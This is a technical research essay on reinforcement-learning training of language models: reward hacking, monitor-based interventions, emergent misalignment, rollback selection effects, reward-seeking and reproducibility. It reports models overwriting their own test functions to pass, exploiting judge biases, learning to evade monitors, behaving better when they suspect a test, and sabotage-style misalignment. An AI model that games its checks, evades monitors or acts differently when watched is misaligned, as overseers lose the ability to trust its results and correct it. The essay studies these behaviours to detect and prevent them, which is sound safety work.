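He et al. found that a seemingly harmless penalty on very long responses stalled their run. It lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from about 55% to 50%, and entropy fell to between 0.5 and 0.6. Removing the penalty would address the cause of the plateau, whereas a hard reset in a run with $\beta = 0$ would act only through the optimizer.

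## Harmful behaviour that stability checks miss

A training run can stay stable for thousands of steps and still teach the policy behaviour its developers don't want. For example, the policy may earn reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The reward then rises, and the updates can stay at an ordinary size, so alarms on reward, loss or KL divergence don't go off. A rule that returns to the highest-scoring checkpoint is even worse, because it favours the checkpoints with the most reward hacking.

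### A model that learned to overwrite its tests

*Steering RL Training* (2025) describes a simple case in which Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, was trained with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. A function called `run_tests()` checked each solution. The prompt named this function but did not mention the loophole that a solution could include its own `run_tests()`, which would replace the real one.

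Before training, the model tried this in 0.09% of its responses. In every run without a countermeasure, hacks outnumbered correct solutions within about 80 to 100 steps. On evaluation problems, 79% of the trained model's responses were hacks, meaning they passed only the model's own tests. Another 14% solved the problem but also replaced the test function. Some replacements returned without testing anything, and others contained wrong test cases that matched a wrong answer. The evaluation varied the function's name, so the model had learned to do more than repeat a memorized string. Models trained without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time.

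A KL alarm would have had little to detect. Attempts to replace the tests rose from 0.09% to about 93% of responses, and the smallest KL divergence per response that allows such a change is

$$0.93\,\ln\frac{0.93}{0.0009} + 0.07\,\ln\frac{0.07}{0.9991} \approx 6.3$$

In a response of 500 tokens, that is about 0.013 per token. With *DeepSeekMath*'s coefficient of 0.04, the penalty would be about 0.0005 per token, while a rewarded response typically has an advantage of around 1. The real divergence was probably larger, but ordinary learning also adds to it, and a KL chart does not show how much of it comes from that learning. In experiments, too, a modest penalty did not reliably prevent reward hacking. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four models with KL coefficients of 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and each model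 learned to hack at most of these settings.

The same thing happens when a language model does the scoring. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge model a known bias by adding a bonus of 0.5 for a feature such as self-praise or certain words, and separately recorded the score without the bonus. In six of eight runs, the training reward kept climbing while the score without the bonus fell or levelled off. The policy began exploiting the bonus for certain words at steps 91 and 116, but didn't begin exploiting the one for self-praise until steps 460 and 478. A check that finds no exploitation at step 200 is therefore weak evidence that the same run will be free of it at step 500.

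### Penalizing flagged responses or leaving them out

If a monitor can recognize reward hacks, engineers can act before the update and have nothing to roll back. *Steering RL Training* compares penalizing flagged responses by subtracting from their reward with screening them out of the update.

Suppose the correct format earns 0.5 and passing the tests earns 3 more. In a group of eight responses, two are correct, two are hacks and four fail. Without a monitor, the hacks and the correct solutions both get an advantage of +1. With a penalty of 3, each hack gets an advantage of −0.58, so the update makes it less likely. Screening gives the hacks no advantage, so the update doesn't directly make them more or less likely.

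The experiments used three random seeds for each combination of method and monitor. One monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations.

| Result | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking after training, with a perfect monitor | About 0% | 0.9% |
| Runs that hacked, with the probe | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Runs that ended above 20% hacking, all monitors | 1 | 4 |
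| Coding accuracy at equal monitor accuracy | Lower | About 2.3 points higher |

Even with a perfect monitor, screening did not prevent all hacking. Correct solutions that also replaced the test function stayed in the update, so the model replaced it increasingly often, and some full hacks followed. Penalties did more damage when the monitor was wrong, because GRPO applies the penalty to every token of a wrongly flagged response.

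A penalty must also be large enough to make up for the hacks the monitor misses. If the monitor catches a share $q$ of the hacks and the penalty is $P$, an average hack in the example earns $3.5 - qP$. This is less than the 0.5 earned by an honest failure only if $P > 3/q$. With $q = 0.9$ and $P = 3$, the average hack earns 0.8, which is still more than an honest failure. One run with a 90%-accurate monitor failed in this way. Screening can fail when the probe becomes less accurate. In one run where this happened, the probe removed more than half of the batch, and the hacks it missed then dominated the small update that remained.

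Training against a monitor can also teach the policy to evade it. In the runs that hacked, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points between the first and last ten steps. Too few runs hacked to establish the cause, but *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports that models can learn to evade even highly accurate monitors, and that the monitors that suppress hacking best are evaded more often because they give the policy more information during training. With better-designed monitors, hacking fell from 70–100% to 0% in two other environments, medical chat and biography writing.

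### From reward hacking to wider misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow training task to unrelated situations. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025) reported it in models that had learned to hack the company's own coding environments. The hacks had been described to the models beforehand, in the prompt or in synthetic documents. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, summarize the result as strong and consistent misalignment on every evaluation, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. Three measures were effective against it: preventing the hacks, diverse safety training, and inoculation prompting, which invites the hack during training so that the model doesn't associate it with wrongdoing.

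Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce this with open models and found consistent hacking but inconsistent misalignment. The table shows the runs in which models learned about the hacks from synthetic documents and then hacked. Frame Colleague and Monitor Disruption are two of the misalignment tests.

| Model and seed | Overall misalignment (%) | Frame Colleague (%) | Monitor Disruption (%) |
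|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 12.8 | 65 | 4 |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 10.0 | 39 | 10 |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 6.3 | 25 | 9 |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 5.7 | 15 | 15 |

Most of the effect comes from one test, and results vary widely between seeds of the same model. The 7-billion-parameter model's overall increase in misalignment is also uncertain, because misalignment rose slightly in a comparison run with no hacks available too.

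These figures don't show when the wider misbehaviour begins. Golechha and colleagues tested every checkpoint of one 7-billion-parameter run, but for the others they chose a checkpoint just after hacking had peaked. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) show changes between training stages more clearly in *Countdown-Code*. They trained models on arithmetic puzzles with editable tests, then gave them ordinary programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% in the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 38% after reinforcement learning. In Qwen3-8B it was still 3% after supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning raised it to 17%. The hacking carried over to a new task, which is a narrower change than sabotage or deception.

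Yudelson and Ivanov found that models can learn to hack their training tasks without becoming broadly misaligned. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on many kinds of hackable programming task, with no synthetic documents and no KL penalty. Both models learned to hack, and hacking on a held-out task rose steadily over training. Yet their scores on Anthropic's six misalignment tests stayed near zero, apart from one test that Kimi sometimes failed before training as well. Both models do become misaligned after supervised training on bad examples. The synthetic documents may matter because they could lead a model to treat hacking as part of a malicious character, but no experiment has isolated their effect.

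In the replication, models trained with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.02 more often wrote reasoning about solving the problem honestly and then submitted a hack. Golechha and colleagues treat this result as tentative because it comes from a few runs. If the result holds, a penalty meant to keep training stable could make hacking harder to detect from the model's reasoning.

### Evidence that safety can survive

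Reinforcement learning doesn't always weaken a model's safety. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming with automatically checked answers. Across five sets of harmful prompts, the share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points on average. It rose by 24.8 points in models trained on written solutions by supervised fine-tuning instead.

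Their theory explains when this should happen. Let $s$ be the probability that a type of response is safe, $g$ the probability that it earns the reward, and $w = e^{g/\beta}$. For the best policy under a KL penalty, the change in the safety rate is at most

$$\frac{|\text{Cov}(s, w)|}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

where both quantities are computed under the reference policy. If safety and success are independent, the covariance is zero and safety does not change. A correct answer to an algebra problem has little to do with how a model treats a request for a weapon, so the assumption is plausible there. It fails when the unsafe response is the one that earns the reward.

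A worst-case bound doesn't need the independence assumption, but it is often too loose to help. If the original model succeeds 10% of the time and the trained policy always succeeds, the bound on the change is $\sqrt{1/0.1 - 1} = 3$, although a rate cannot change by more than 1. The reassurance therefore comes from the independence assumption and the measurements.

The average combines uneven results. On the largest set, with 1,000 prompts, the harmful share rose in four of the six trained models and fell sharply in two that started from a mathematics model with poor safety. Three of the rises were small enough to be noise. The fourth, from 9.9% to 15.7% in the 32-billion-parameter model, was about four standard errors. The training used early stopping, and none of the tasks rewarded the model for acting on a harmful request.

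That condition fails for search. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* reports that PPO and GRPO training for search reduced refusal rates by up to 41.2% in Qwen and Llama models, and that damage appeared after as few as 50 steps. The paper attributes this to a reward that encourages accurate queries whether or not the request is harmful. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that the link between reward and harm matters more than whether a program can check the reward.

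### What a recovery can bring back

Rollbacks and reference resets add three hazards. These are inferences with varying amounts of indirect support, because no study cited here has tested any of them in a recovered run.

A rollback can undo fixes made after the checkpoint was saved. Suppose engineers correct a faulty answer checker at step 300, add safety training at step 400, and return to step 250 after a collapse. The restored weights were trained without either change. If the checkpoint also restores the old settings, the run will use the faulty checker again. Engineers can reinstate the corrected checker quickly, but they have to repeat the safety training. This is a direct inference from what a checkpoint stores. Losing that training would be serious in a run like Anthropic's, where diverse safety training was one of the measures that worked.

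The second hazard is that the restored checkpoint already contains the hack. If a policy trained on LeetCode problems started hacking at step 90 and the run collapsed at step 180, rolling back to step 150 would restore a policy that hacks. Golechha and colleagues saw something similar without a rollback. In several long runs, the reward fell almost to zero, and with further training the model learned to hack again, more robustly than before. A reward alarm would have detected the fall, but the high-reward checkpoints before it already contained the hack. When Yudelson and Ivanov's GPT-OSS model began to produce random tokens, they discarded the end of the run and kept earlier checkpoints. They wanted models that hack, but an engineer who acted only on the random tokens would also have kept the hacking.

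A checkpoint with a low hacking rate can still lead back to hacking when training resumes. In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two small models permission to rewrite their tests. For about ten steps, the models tried to hack the tests but failed because their solutions could not pass the tests they wrote. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly attempted honest solutions. They then returned to rewriting the tests, using versions that only printed results and could not fail. The pattern appeared with all five random seeds. A checkpoint from step 20 would look honest, but training from it would probably lead back to hacking if the problems stayed as hard and the tests stayed editable. Limiting how many correct solutions could contribute to each update shortened the honest phase.

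The cause can even predate reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models on 15,599 example solutions, about 1.2% of which cheated. The models started reinforcement learning with almost no hacking, but several were exploiting the tests within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a hacking rate of 96%. The same model did not learn to hack without the fine-tuning, or when the researchers removed the cheating examples first. Rolling back to any reinforcement learning checkpoint would not fix a run like this, so engineers would have to clean the data and repeat the fine-tuning.

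Reference resets are the third hazard. Each one replaces a safety-trained model with a less constrained copy, and $n$ exact phases are equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by $n$. The guarantee from Cho and colleagues is also relative to the current reference. If each phase raises the harmful share by one percentage point, every comparison with the latest reference looks acceptable, but the share has risen by ten points after ten phases. This hazard arises only in tasks where the reward favours unsafe responses.

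### What a behavioural alarm has to measure

The most direct signal is the gap between the training reward and an independent measure of the same responses. For programming tasks, this measure can come from hidden tests that the policy cannot edit, and comparing files before and after each attempt can reveal tampering. Monitoring should count failed and unnecessary hacking attempts as well as successful ones, because attempts to replace the tests increased even in runs where screening removed every full hack. For tasks without a definite answer, a stronger judge helps, but *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that it still misses failures the rubric leaves out.

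Comparing responses over time also helps detect hacking. Wang and colleagues tested whether several detectors could find the step at which hacking began without access to the clean score. An AI agent that compared early and late responses found the onset in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Two monitors that judged the reasoning at each step separately missed three of the six, and access to the training reward did not help. A response full of self-praise can look normal by itself, and the drift is visible only in comparison with responses from 200 steps earlier.

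To catch safety losses, the alarm also needs to test the model on a fixed set of harmful requests in the setting where the model will work. For a search agent, the test should cover the queries it sends as well as its final answers. The baseline should be the original safety-trained model. At least one monitor should stay out of the reward, so that training doesn't reward the policy for evading it.

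The checkpoint that engineers keep needs a fresh evaluation, because earlier results came from different weights, perhaps on an abandoned branch. General benchmarks are not enough. In one of the self-praise runs, the model scored 23.7 on a test of following instructions, compared with 33.3 after training with the clean reward. On ArenaHard, however, the damaged model scored higher, at 10.5 against 8.5. The final tests should also differ from the ones that triggered rollbacks or selected the checkpoint, since repeated selection changes the probability that a passing model is aligned. The model should not be told that it is being tested, either. When Golechha and colleagues told a misaligned model that it was being evaluated, it misbehaved less, though the samples were small.

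Sampling alone can miss a rare behaviour. At the untrained LeetCode model's rate of 0.09%, 1,000 responses would contain no attempts about 41% of the time. A more sensitive check is to train a disposable copy of the checkpoint for about 100 more steps in an environment with a known loophole. If the copy starts hacking much sooner than a copy of the original model, the checkpoint probably has a tendency that its current responses don't show. These studies suggest this check but did not try it on recovered models.

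## Whether rollback biases which policies survive

When an alarm triggers a rollback, the run continues from a policy that did not set the alarm off. If policies with a certain trait set off the alarm less often, rollback therefore makes that trait more common among the policies that survive, even if no gradient update reinforced it.

Let $s$ be 1 for a continuation that ends with the trait and 0 for one that ends without it, and let $a$ be the continuation's chance of getting past the alarm. The share with the trait is higher among survivors than among all continuations by

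$$\frac{\text{Cov}(a, s)}{\mathbb{E}[a]}$$

Suppose that 20% of the runs continued from a checkpoint learn to cheat on their tests, and that a fall in reward triggers a rollback. Cheating keeps the reward steady, so suppose also that 90% of the cheating runs avoid rollback, compared with 70% of the others. Cheating runs would then make up 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.56), or 24%, of the survivors.

The formula also shows when a filter has no effect. If all the continuations from a checkpoint cheat, the survivors do too, however often the engineer retries. If cheating and honest continuations set off the alarm equally often, the share stays at 20%.

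Alarms on loss, gradient size or KL divergence may come close to meeting that second condition, because engineers design them to detect numerical trouble. Any effect on behaviour is a side effect, and its direction is hard to predict. A reward alarm would favour a policy that cheats steadily, while a gradient alarm would remove one whose cheating produces huge updates. An alarm on behaviour is supposed to remove policies that cheat, so the concern there is the cheating it fails to detect.

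### Discarding a model or training it to pass

Suppose a developer has many ideas for training an aligned model, one that pursues what its developers intend, but only 10% of the ideas work. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones pass, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. A pass therefore raises the chance that a model is aligned from 10% to 50%. If the developer discards each model that fails and trains another using a new idea drawn at random, the first model to pass still has a 50% chance of being aligned. The developer needs 5.6 training runs on average to get a model that passes.

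The result can be much worse if the developer adds the test to the training objective. A misaligned model that fails may need only a small change in its weights to pass, and gradient descent will probably find that change before the larger one that would make the model aligned. In the extreme case every model passes, and the chance of alignment stays at 10%.

The best argument for rollback as a safety measure is that a discarded continuation leaves no gradient behind, so the policy never learns what would have avoided triggering the alarm. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) explores another way to avoid training against a monitor. Its method, GRAFT, still trains on the detected hacks but confines those updates to a separate set of parameters, which is removed after training. With small models and simple monitors, this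 also prevented hacks that the monitors could not detect.

There is a good reply to the argument, which is that some tests do more good inside training. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{odds of alignment after a pass} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{misaligned})}$$

Training on the test usually makes the last ratio smaller, but it can also raise the odds before the test. The table's last row uses invented figures for a case where the second effect is larger.

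| Use of the test | Aligned before the test | Ratio of pass rates | Aligned after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held back as a filter | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| Trained on, and models only learn to pass | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Trained on, and some models become aligned | 40% | 2 | 57% |

The last row is most plausible early in training, when a model is too weak to fake a good result and its values may still be forming. If the developer waits until the end to run the same test, the model might be able to get around it easily. Cost also matters because only 18% of models pass in the example, so a developer who can afford two runs has a 33% chance of getting any model through the filter.

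Some tests should not be used for filtering or training. If a test counts how many mistakes a model admits to, honest models would fail and models that hide their mistakes would pass, so filtering on it would lower the chance of alignment.

A held-back test can also show which ideas don't work, but this improves the odds for the next model only if the developer then drops those ideas. An ordinary rollback is closer to keeping them, because it retries the same idea with a few settings changed.

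### Repeated failures from one checkpoint

The 50% figure assumes that each new model has a fresh chance of being aligned. Continuations from one checkpoint may not. Suppose that alignment was settled before the checkpoint, so that every continuation is aligned or none is, and that the test's errors are independent from one continuation to the next. The odds start at 1 to 9. Each failure divides them by 9, because a misaligned policy is nine times as likely to fail, and a pass multiplies them by 9. After $k$ failures and then a pass, the odds of alignment are

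$$\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{1}{9^k} \times 9 = \frac{1}{9^k}$$

The chance is 50% with no failures, 10% after one, and about 1% after two. It falls because the failures are evidence about all the models, including the one that finally passes, and a single pass can't outweigh several failures. The model that passes is no worse than the ones before it.

That evidence is lost if nobody records the failures. An engineer who retries until something passes will always report a pass, whether or not the checkpoint was aligned, so the pass is no evidence either way and the chance remains 10%. If the number of attempts is limited, a pass still provides some evidence, even to a reader who knows only the limit and that one attempt passed.

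| Most attempts allowed | Chance of alignment, given a pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 5 | 21% |
| 10 | 15% |
| No limit | 10% |

Failures on a stability alarm are not evidence of misalignment if aligned and misaligned policies are equally prone to loss spikes. In that case, even forty failed attempts to get past a spike leave the odds that the model is aligned unchanged. A log that records only the number of rollbacks, and not the alarm that caused each one, is therefore of little use for estimating those odds.

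The figures for repeated failures assume that alignment was certainly settled before the checkpoint. If it is equally likely that each continuation draws alignment afresh, a pass after one failure leaves a 35% chance of alignment, and a pass after two failures leaves 32%. This chance depends far more on how much the continuations share than on the exact accuracy of the test.

The evidence is mixed on whether rollback biases which policies survive. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* focuses on the properties a model has when heavy reinforcement learning begins, and describes rich-get-richer dynamics. If early tendencies grow in this way, a checkpoint could determine much about the policies trained from it. But in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model 60 times from the same weights, with the same prompts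 in the same order, and the runs ended with very different personalities. Some claimed to have feelings, some professed loyalty to the Party, and others wrote strings of hyphenated words. The model chose its own rewards, which probably produced more variety than a fixed reward would.

The test's errors may not be independent either. The test is likely to miss the same flaws in continuations that share most of their history, so a second pass from the same checkpoint adds less evidence than the first.

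### Keeping the best checkpoint

Many engineers return to the checkpoint with the highest score, which filters checkpoints more strictly than an alarm does. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and each test score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen checkpoint looks about 3.7 points better than it is.

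Small real differences between the checkpoints reduce this error only slightly. If true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner appears to lead the average by about 4.2 points, of which only 0.8 is real. Testing the winner again on new questions gives an unbiased score, provided the engineer doesn't then choose again.

An inflated score is fairly harmless by itself, since the chosen checkpoint is no worse than the others. Choosing by score does more damage when an unwanted trait raises the score. If half of the 20 checkpoints have a habit that adds 2 points, such as flattering the judge, the highest-scoring checkpoint has that habit about 89% of the time. Retesting with the same judge would not reveal the problem.

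### Which traits gradient updates spread

Ordinary training also selects traits that nobody chose, and researchers have measured this much more directly than selection by rollback. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe it with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. Let $\omega$ be a response's probability after an update divided by its probability before, and let $s$ now be the response's score on some trait. If the score of a given response never changes, the average score changes by

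$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

If 20% of responses flatter the user, and an update makes those responses 1.2 times as likely and the rest 0.95 times as likely, flattery rises to 24%. This can happen even if the reward has nothing to do with flattery, as long as flattering responses happen to be better in some way that the reward does measure. The same equation applies to rollback, with $\omega$ replaced by each continuation's chance of survival divided by the average chance.

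Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation on an artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each, where they could calculate every term exactly. The trait rose when it correlated positively with quality and fell when it correlated negatively, although the reward was identical in both cases. They then trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompts included a user's suggested answer, which was correct between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They measured sycophancy by comparing how often the model chose a wrong answer when the user suggested it with how often it chose that answer when the user suggested a different wrong one. Over 100 updates, the sum of the estimated covariances closely matched the measured change.

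The trait most relevant to which policies survive is the tendency to pursue whatever the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this tendency in checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One version described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other swapped these preferences. The copies then faced a coding task in which they had to choose between finishing and keeping an explicit promise.

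| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two versions grew from 16 points to 78. Fourteen coding evaluations with harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, showed a similar trend on average. The later checkpoints sided with the grader over users or developers more often, but their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. Giving the model opposite beliefs about two authorities matters because a model told only that graders like double quotes might reasonably infer that users like them too.

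If other runs show the same trend, rolling back to an early checkpoint would restore a policy that is less oriented toward its grader, and choosing the late checkpoint with the best score would select one that is more oriented toward it. But the trend may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on the open model Olmo 3, using checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect.

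The choice of training tasks may affect when reward-seeking spreads. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. *Physics of RL* suggests, from a toy model, that task variety is one such pressure, because enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare. An engineer who adds new kinds of task after a rollback could therefore change which traits the gradient updates reinforce, separately from any filtering by the alarm.

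### A few rollbacks against thousands of updates

There is a strong case that a few rollbacks hardly matter, because gradient updates can change a policy far more. Rollback only filters the continuations that training produces, so it cannot create a behaviour. If at least half of the possible continuations pass at each stage, one stage can at most double the probability of any outcome, and five stages can multiply it by at most 32. In the LeetCode runs, where models learned to overwrite their tests, attempts rose from 0.09% of responses to about 93% within roughly a hundred updates, a thousandfold increase. Under the same pass-rate assumption, five rollback stages could raise a probability of 0.09% to at most 2.9%.

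Filters usually fall well short of that limit. In the reward alarm example, the share of cheats rose only from 20% to 24%. For the effect to build up in a single run, each checkpoint must also lead to a new mixture of cheating and honest continuations, because later alarms can't raise the share of cheats once the whole lineage cheats.

The case weakens as rollbacks become more frequent or more selective. With 40 stages, the number of rollbacks in the largest *K2-Horizon* model's pretraining, the limit is $2^{40}$, which is too large to rule anything out. The comparison with gradients is reassuring only for traits that affect the reward. If a trait has no connection with the reward, gradients push it in no consistent direction, so a small but steady bias in the alarm could be the main influence on it.

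### Whether hidden misalignment accumulates

Rollback triggered by an alarm removes only the problems that the alarm detects. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal draw a more pessimistic conclusion from this point, which they call the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. They argue that each modification of a model has some chance of making it misaligned and that developers correct only the cases they notice, so hidden misalignment becomes common after enough modifications.

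Suppose that at each training stage an aligned policy has a 5% chance of becoming misaligned in a way the alarm detects and a 0.5% chance of becoming misaligned in a way it misses. Misaligned policies never recover on their own, and each rollback returns to the aligned checkpoint from before that stage. The table shows the result after 100 stages.

| | Aligned | Detectably misaligned | Misaligned and hidden |
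|---|---|---|---|
| No rollback | 0.3% | 90.6% | 9.1% |
| Rollback after every alarm | 59% | 0% | 41% |

Hidden misalignment is more than four times as common with rollback, as predicted. But rollback barely raises the rate at which it arises, from 0.50% to 0.53% per stage. It is more common mainly because many more policies stay aligned long enough to be at risk. The engineer should still roll back, because total misalignment falls from almost 100% to 41%, but should give less weight to the absence of an alarm as the run goes on.

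Drift may also slow down. Clymer and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents that differed in how readily they drifted and how easily developers could detect it. Agents that drifted quickly were soon removed, so the remaining ones took longer and longer to drift. As a result, the share of aligned agents fell only with the logarithm of the number of steps. When fewer agents in the starting population had a drift rate close to zero, much more misalignment became established before the process slowed.

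The argument's weak point is the direction of drift. Alignment is a special state that random changes might disturb, but so is misalignment that can hide from every detector. The hypothesis holds only if there are many more ways of being secretly misaligned than of being aligned, which nobody has tested. A reader of the post also objected that damage to a fine-tuned model would probably return it towards its pretrained behaviour, which might be incoherent but would not involve hidden goals. The post's experiment was inconclusive. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model hardly drifted, while GPT-4o mini became more misaligned and then less so. Clymer and colleagues themselves expect the hypothesis to be wrong or unproblematic.

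### Models that suspect a test

A behavioural alarm works as a filter only if misaligned policies fail it more often than aligned ones. A policy that recognizes the test can behave well during it. In the example where 10% of models are aligned, suppose half of the misaligned models recognize the test and always pass. A pass then raises the chance that a model is aligned to only 15%, instead of 50%. If 90% recognize it, the chance stays at about 10%, so the filter is useless.

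Some models do recognize tests, and Højmark and colleagues give examples of models acting on that suspicion. One chose the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that choice, and another treated the grader's stated preference as a trap. They selected these examples by hand, so the examples don't indicate how common such reasoning is. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning and actions might catch such behaviour, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports from the institute's pre-deployment testing that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

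Reward-seeking makes this problem worse, because a policy that does whatever it expects a grader to reward will also do well on a graded alignment test. The method of Højmark and colleagues avoids part of the difficulty by training the belief about the grader into the weights, since a model might recognize a belief stated in the prompt as a test. Each comparison needs two copies of the model, each fine-tuned on about 20 million tokens of documents, so the method is better suited to auditing the checkpoint engineers decide to keep than to checking the model every hundred steps.

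### An experiment on selection by rollback

The studies cited here measure how gradients change traits or simulate populations of agents, but none directly measures selection by rollback. A direct experiment is feasible with small models. The LeetCode environment with the replaceable test function would suit it because hidden tests can show whether a policy cheats.

For the experiment, researchers could save a checkpoint from each of eight independent training runs at around step 50, before cheating has taken over. They would then start 40 continuations from each checkpoint with different random seeds and run them all for 30 updates, even those that set off an alarm. Ordinary training logs can't provide this comparison, because engineers stop the continuations that fail. With the complete set, researchers could calculate the covariance between cheating and survival for any alarm. They could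 also measure how much of the variation in cheating lies between checkpoints and how much lies between continuations of the same checkpoint, which would test the assumption that the checkpoint determines how much its continuations cheat.

Next, they would continue training from the same eight checkpoints with real interventions:

| Group | Response to an alarm |
|---|---|
| No intervention | None |
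| Stability filter | Roll back when the reward falls or the gradient jumps |
| Behaviour filter | Roll back when a monitor detects too much cheating |
| Random rollback | Roll back at random moments, as often as the filters do |
| Training against the monitor | Subtract a penalty from the reward of each flagged response |

Each run would end after the same number of retained updates. The experiment needs the random group because rollbacks also add sampling and change when updates happen, which could affect cheating even without selection.

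If the cheating rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting a 5-point difference with 80% power takes about 64 runs per group, or eight from each checkpoint. Five such groups, with 100 retained updates per run, require 32,000 updates plus the discarded ones. Zhong used 36,000 updates to train the 60 models with different personalities, so this scale is realistic for a model of about the same size as those.

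The covariances from the first stage would predict how much each filter should change the cheating rate when it is first used. A larger change later in the run would mean that further training amplifies what the filter selects, while a smaller change would mean that gradient updates undo it. The hidden tests would also allow a comparison between filtering with the monitor and training against it. If the monitor flags cheating equally often in both groups but the penalized models cheat more on the hidden tests, using the monitor to discard failures is safer than using it as a penalty.

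## Whether a recovered run can be reproduced

After a rollback, the final model depends partly on which continuation the team kept, so another team with the same code and data may get a different model. Reproducing the run can mean replaying it exactly, training again with a new random seed and getting similar behaviour, or following the recipe without an engineer stepping in when training fails. A run can be reproducible in one of these senses but not the others. An exact replay doesn't show whether the original run succeeded by luck, and a recipe that gives similar accuracy with every seed can still produce models that behave differently in other ways.

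### Replaying a run exactly

Exact replay works in practice when the random states are saved and the order of addition is fixed. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, all five repeats of one run matched bit for bit on two machines with the same type of GPU.

The match depended on details that engineers could easily change when they resume a run. The study used GRPO to train a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. Each update used 32 responses, which the GPU could process all at once or in smaller groups. The grouping doesn't affect the gradient in exact arithmetic, but it changes the rounding, and in a one-step test the resulting updates differed by about 2%. After 300 steps, models from six different groupings solved between 33% and 46% of the test puzzles and admitted between 19% and 85% of their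 failures. Changing the type of GPU altered the responses from the first step, and the two final models admitted 79% and 20% of their failures.

An engineer who resumes a run on different hardware may get a different continuation, even after restoring every random state. Exact replay requires a record of the GPU type, the software versions and how each batch was grouped. For an asynchronous run, the record also has to include which version of the weights generated each response and when the response reached the trainer.

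Even with exact replay, an engineer who tests a repair by changing one setting needs several runs at each value, because any change, even one as irrelevant as the grouping, sends the run down a different path. A single replay with a lower learning rate could differ from the original because of the learning rate or because of an amplified rounding error.

### Ten continuations from one checkpoint

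The study's continuation experiment restored everything and changed only the later random numbers. Before reinforcement learning, the models had learned to admit failure from 1,000 examples, 135 of which ended with an admission. During reinforcement learning, the reward depended only on solving the puzzle, and there was no KL penalty. The researchers measured failure disclosure, the share of failed attempts in which the model acknowledges that it found no solution. In the other failed attempts, the model stops without comment or presents a wrong answer as correct.

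Researchers saved the full training state of two runs, including the weights and random-number generators, at steps 150 and 240. They restored each checkpoint and trained ten continuations from it to step 300, using the same prompts in the same order but different random numbers for sampling.

| Shared checkpoint | Failures admitted at step 300, lowest to highest | Puzzles solved at step 300, lowest to highest |
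|---|---|---|
| Run 1, step 150 | 56–91% | 62–73% |
| Run 1, step 240 | 61–87% | 57–71% |
| Run 2, step 150 | 11–88% | 46–72% |
| Run 2, step 240 | 18–53% | 62–70% |

Accuracy was measured on 100 puzzles, so chance alone could spread the scores of ten equally good models over about 15 points. Three of the four accuracy ranges are narrower than that. The fourth, for the continuations from run 2's step-150 checkpoint, is wider, but disclosure varied about three times as much as accuracy there. In four more sets of ten, the measured rate was how often the models wrote a meaningless phrase they had learned to add after failing. Across all eight sets, the standard deviation of the measured rate ranged from 7 to 27 points, with a median of 10.

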